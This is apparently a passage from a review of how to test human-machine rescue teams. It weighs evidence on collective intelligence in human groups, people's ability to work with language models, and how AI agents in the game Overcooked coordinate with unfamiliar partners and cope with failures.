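The Department expects testing to continue after a system enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. A failure that happens once in 500 rescues would have a 94% chance of not appearing in thirty. The Department therefore recommends logging the system's performance, collecting users' comments, running regular exercises and having specialists try to make the system fail. Real missions would add tasks that no tester thought of, but they would not be a random sample, because commanders will tend to send the team where they expect it to do well. Testers would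 also have to record the jobs the team was not given.

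## How far team performance has carried over to new tasks, partners and failures

Researchers have given groups new tasks, paired machines with new partners, and made equipment fail mid-mission. Most of these experiments changed only one thing, so a machine that can work with new partners may have done so in only one game. The evidence on new tasks comes mainly from human-only groups.

### Groups of people on new tasks

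People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether the same is true of groups. If so, testers could predict how a group would do on a new task from its results on a few others.

In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Each group did five short tasks and then played checkers against a computer. The researchers combined each group's scores on the short tasks into one number, *c* (for collective intelligence), and compared it with the group's checkers score.

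| Measure | Correlation with the checkers score |
|---|---|
| All five tasks combined (*c*) | 0.52 |
| Typing as a group | 0.44 |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.39 |
| Visual puzzles | 0.38 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.37 |
| Brainstorming | 0.17 |
| Members' average intelligence | 0.18 |
| Most intelligent member's score | 0.13 |

The combined score predicted checkers performance better than any single task did, which supports testing a team on several tasks. Brainstorming alone was a very weak predictor. But the correlation of 0.52 comes from only 40 groups, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.72.

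Woolley and colleagues also report that a single factor explained 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, while the next factor explained 18%. The first figure sounds more impressive than it is. The average correlation between any two of the five tasks was only 0.28, and five tasks that are all correlated at that level give a first factor of:

(1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5 ≈ 42%

Five unrelated tasks would give about 20%. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, but a group's score on one task only weakly predicted its score on another.

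The second study gave an architectural design task to 152 groups of two to five people. Again, *c* predicted the groups' results and members' average intelligence did not. But intelligence did predict results when 63 people did the task alone (*r* = 0.33). Testing the members separately would therefore have helped to predict their individual results but not their group's.

Groups with a higher *c* shared the talking more equally, and their members were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. So a rescue programme that asked its crews how satisfied they were with their team might learn little about how well those crews would perform on another task.

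Each group kept the same members throughout, and in the first study the new task came at the end of the same session. The results don't show whether a group's advantage lasts for months or continues after its members change.

### The dispute over a general factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. The factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also identified two features of the data that could have inflated the correlations between tasks. Some groups seemed to have made little effort, which would lower their scores on every task. The data were also nested, since the same few individuals contributed to all of their group's scores, so some of the consistency may have come from the individuals rather than from how they worked together.

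Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in a larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, which also predicted results on tasks outside the set used to measure it. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its collective intelligence, ahead of its members' skills and its composition.

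That finding gives some support to Wojton and colleagues' claim that measuring interaction can reveal whether a team is effective in general. It is better evidence than their briefing contains, because researchers compared the measurements with results on other tasks. But the groups were all human, and a correlation doesn't show that improving how a group works together would improve its results everywhere.

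Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, estimated how well the factor predicts a separate task. Across nine such tasks and 857 groups, the average correlation was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. This is half the figure for checkers in the original study. If scores follow a bell curve, the two correlations have these practical meanings:

| Correlation | Chance that a group in the top half on *c* is also in the top half on the new task |
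|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.26 | 58% |
| 0.52 | 67% |

A 58% chance of picking the better crew is slightly better than a coin toss. It could help an official choose which of many crews to send to a flood, but it would be a poor reason to certify any particular crew for floods.

Rowe and colleagues also noticed that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt partly or completely failed. Woolley also co-wrote the 2021 analysis that found strong support for it. Independent researchers often used different tasks, so the factor may depend on how researchers measure it, and neither side necessarily made a mistake.

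The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. *High-performing teams* describes a review by Graf-Drasch and co-authors, who found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles and numerical reasoning. Groups had several separate strengths on tasks that involved planning, conflict or creativity. A rescue with too few medics and competing priorities is probably closer to these tasks, for which one general score is least informative.

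In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a collection with the same number of studies, people and groups as the 2021 analysis. They found that a model with three related abilities (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fitted the data better than other plausible models, particularly for established groups. If this is right, a crew that reasons well about where to search might still be bad at noticing that the robot has stopped, so a test of new tasks would need to include some that depend on each ability.

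Adding a machine could change these results. It is unclear what equal turn-taking would mean for a drone that sends 300 alerts, and the drone has no eyes in which the medic could read emotions. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) designed software that infers what team members know from their messages and decides when to intervene. They conclude that the software could raise a team's collective intelligence above what people achieve alone. But their data came from 29 teams of five people with no machine, so they had no record of how people react when software interrupts them.

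### A person's ability to work with AI

If some people are consistently good at working with AI, a programme could select them and expect its teams to do better with more than one system. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without a language model. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form:

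probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If her ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to about 73%. Riedl and Weidmann estimated separate abilities for working alone and working with the model. Two people who do equally well alone can therefore have different chances of answering the same question correctly when they work with the model.

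The ability to work well alone and the ability to work well with the model turned out to be distinct. People who were better at inferring what others know, and adapting to it, did better with the model but no better alone. Someone with this skill might notice that the model's answer doesn't fit the question and add the missing detail. Riedl and Weidmann report that the people who were best alone still did best overall, while weaker ones gained most from the model's help.

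On average, GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain synergy, but it is what Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation, because it is measured against the person working alone.

Riedl and Weidmann did not test transfer to a different kind of work. The questions were all reasoning tasks, and people worked with the model in conversation. They do not report whether people who did well would also be good at supervising a robot or working with a machine that acts before being asked. They also found that a person's perspective-taking varied from moment to moment and affected the quality of the model's replies, so a short test of this ability could misjudge someone even on the same task.

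### Machines with unfamiliar partners

The Hanabi programs that trained only with copies of themselves did badly with unfamiliar partners, because each had learned a strategy that relied on its partner behaving exactly as it did.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why the same kind of training works better in competitive games. An agent that prepares for a perfect opponent has prepared for the worst, so an opponent's mistake can only help it. In one example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake lowers the score. In their example, the agent chooses a path that would earn 8 points if its partner also chose perfectly, but the partner errs and they get 1.

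To study this, Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it, as many times as they can. Some kitchens are so cramped that the players keep bumping into each other. In another, neither player can reach everything needed to make and serve a soup, so they have to pass things across a counter.

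Suppose one soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to fetch the onion while the agent serves the soup, but she is standing near the dishes and reaches for one instead. An agent that assumes she will follow the fastest plan also goes for a dish, and nobody fetches the onion.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing a game together, then trained a model to imitate them. Some agents trained with this model, and others trained with copies of themselves. In the tests, each agent played with a second model, which imitated people from separate recordings. The agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies and much worse with the second model. That model's humanlike clumsiness was only part of the reason, because an agent that had trained with it scored considerably higher.

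When paired with real people, the agents trained on human play did better in most kitchens, but the difference was statistically significant in only some. The effect was therefore weaker than in the simulations and weaker than the summary by Kulveit and colleagues suggests. Training and testing used the same recipe and kitchens, and only the partner was new.

Cooke and colleagues found the same pattern with their software pilot, which scored much lower with people than with simple software teammates. A standalone test with simulated partners can overstate how well a machine will work with others.

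### Practising with beginners as well as experts

Recording enough human players to train a machine is expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a variety of simulated partners instead. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved a version of each before training, about halfway to its final score, and when fully trained. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 versions. The saved versions did not learn any further, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

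The researchers also trained an agent with only the fully trained partners. The table shows the average number of soups each pair delivered per game, across five kitchens.

| Partner in the test | Trained with partners at all three skill levels | Trained only with skilled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Software imitation of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied software agents that had learned the game | 11.2 | 6.9 |
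| Untrained software agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Practice with unskilled partners helped even when the partner in the test was skilled. Adding partners with different neural network designs brought no further improvement. This suggests that a rescue robot could benefit more from practising with new and clumsy medics than with simulated experts of several different designs, although results from a kitchen game can't establish this.

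Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played with agents from every training method in a random order. Pairs scored significantly higher with the agent that had practised with partners of all skill levels than with agents trained with copies of themselves or with imitations of people, and participants preferred it as a partner. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with strangers in a kitchen it knows, but the experiment did not test the agents in a new kitchen or on a new task.

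Training with partners of varied skill does not prepare a machine for a partner who wants something different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues kept adding onions to her tomato soup, which made it worthless. All the agent's practice partners had played for the highest score, so none of them favoured tomatoes. A robot that has practised only with partners who follow the official priorities could have similar trouble with a medic who insists on treating children first.

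People also settle on different habits, such as which way to walk round a kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that deliberately trains partners with incompatible habits. Researchers tested four agents with 25 people in one ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained by the new method beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner (*p* = 0.045). The participants did follow several different conventions, which supports the rationale for the method. But a *p*-value of 0.045 is weak evidence when researchers compare four agents with the same standard, and success in one kitchen is little evidence of success in others.

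In experiments like these, the person is often new to the machine but becomes an expert at the task while playing. The participant instructions in *CooT* (2025) describe a warm-up and then a game with each of seven agents in each of three kitchens, so a player has had 20 scored games of practice before her last one. Changing the order of the agents for each player keeps this practice from favouring one agent, but the average score is still higher than two complete strangers would get. A replacement medic who first meets the robot in a disaster would not have had this practice.

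### New kitchens, but the same job

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) tested agents in new kitchens as well as with new partners. The agents trained in 6,000 computer-generated kitchens and then played in five they had never seen. The new method scored higher than the alternatives in all five. This is a harder test than those of Carroll and Strouse, because the agents could not have memorised the kitchens. However, the partner was a software imitation of a person, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones.

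The generated kitchens were also similar to one another, despite their number. They were all seven squares by five and contained the same kinds of objects. The generator in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) ensures that players can reach at least one onion pile, one plate pile, one pot and one place to serve. The floor plan changes, but players still have to make and deliver soup. For the rescue team, this is like moving to another collapsed building, which provides evidence for certifying the team for collapsed buildings but not for floods.

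Overcooked may not test coordination as well as researchers had assumed. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated why agents fail with new partners. An agent that trains with a copy of itself sees only the situations that the two of them create. A new partner might leave an onion on an unusual counter, a situation the agent never met in training. Adding such situations to the training removed much of the problem. The researchers concluded that most failures came from unfamiliar situations rather than from a deeper difficulty in coordinating, and that Overcooked is unsuitable for measuring coordination with new partners.

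This gives another possible explanation for the results of Strouse and colleagues. Their varied partners may have helped mainly by exposing the agent to more situations in the kitchen, without teaching it to understand people. Scores would still have improved, but the improvement might not carry over to a task in which partners must agree on something new.

Gessler and colleagues therefore designed a second version of the game. In some of its kitchens, players have to work out a way to communicate during play, and having seen every possible situation in training is not enough to do well. A similar test for the rescue team would be to break the radio and see whether the robot and the medic can agree on what the robot's flashing lights mean. Most Overcooked studies include no such test, so their results can't be used to predict whether a team could do this.

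### Failures during a mission

In the experiment by Strouse and colleagues, practising with beginners helped the agent most when its partner was completely unskilled, which resembles working with a teammate who has stopped functioning. But the agent had met this kind of partner in training, so the result shows that practice with one kind of failure helps when that kind happens again. It gives less reason to expect success with a new kind.

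In the drone experiments, teams that Johnson, Demir and colleagues had trained to share information recovered from more of the pilot's failures than the control group did, but from no more of the equipment failures, even though the crew, simulated aircraft and photography task stayed the same. Testers therefore should not assume that a crew that handles a faulty robot can also handle a lost radio link.

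A total count of failures overcome can hide a team's weakness against one kind of failure. Suppose two rescue crews each recover from six failures out of eight. The first crew's two unsuccessful recoveries involve different kinds of failure, while the second crew fails to recover both times the radio goes down. Only the second result points to a particular weakness. Counts for each kind of failure are small, though. A crew with only a 50% chance of recovering from a radio failure would still recover from three in a row one time in eight.

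The firefighting experiment by Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggests that practice with disturbances may help teams in some new conditions. Its teams had already practised with wind and with dryness before they faced the two together, so the experiment tested how they handled a combination of familiar problems. It did not test how they would handle an unfamiliar one, such as a gas leak.

The timing of laboratory failures also makes them easier to handle. Participants in the 30-team drone experiment met planned failures in almost every mission, so they had good reason to expect them. In service, a drone might work properly for three months before it first reports that an occupied room is empty. A medic who had recovered from frequent planned failures might still miss that error.

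### Trained crews in the field

Most of this evidence comes from people who had never met and who worked together for a few hours at most. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* notes that an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams found that most were laboratory experiments with limited relevance to real use. Such experiments are a reasonable way to study one cause at a time, but they leave out much of what distinguishes a working crew.

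A trained crew could adapt better than these volunteers. A medic who can operate the robot without thinking has more attention for a flooded street, and colleagues who have worked with her for years may notice sooner that she needs help. But long practice also creates habits. If the robot has always waited at the foot of the stairs, the medic may step back without looking, and an update that makes it follow her would be more dangerous for her than for a beginner who watches it constantly. None of the players in the kitchen experiments had years of practice, so the results can't show which effect is larger.

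Teams in the field are also usually larger. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a review of research simulations, observes that the Overcooked game used by Carroll and colleagues seems tailored to one person and one agent. A rescue team with a drone, a robot and a medic has three pairs, and coordination can fail separately in each. Replacing the medic changes two pairs, but the drone and robot can carry on as before. A two-player game can't show whether their established routine helps the new medic or leaves her out.

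Rank and responsibility may also affect how people respond when an agent seems to be wrong. An online player who thinks the agent is making a mistake can walk round it without consequence, but a junior medic may hesitate to overrule a robot that her commander has approved, particularly if she will have to explain the decision afterwards. Her reaction to an unfamiliar failure would then depend on the organisation's rules as well as her skill.

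Field trials with real crews have also mostly tested one kind of job. The soldiers at Fort Carson had trained with their robotic vehicles and fired live ammunition, which makes their results more realistic than those from any kitchen game, but all seven of their scored engagements were gunnery. The trial did not measure how the same crews would have done searching a village, using a different vehicle, or working after an exchange of gunners the night before.
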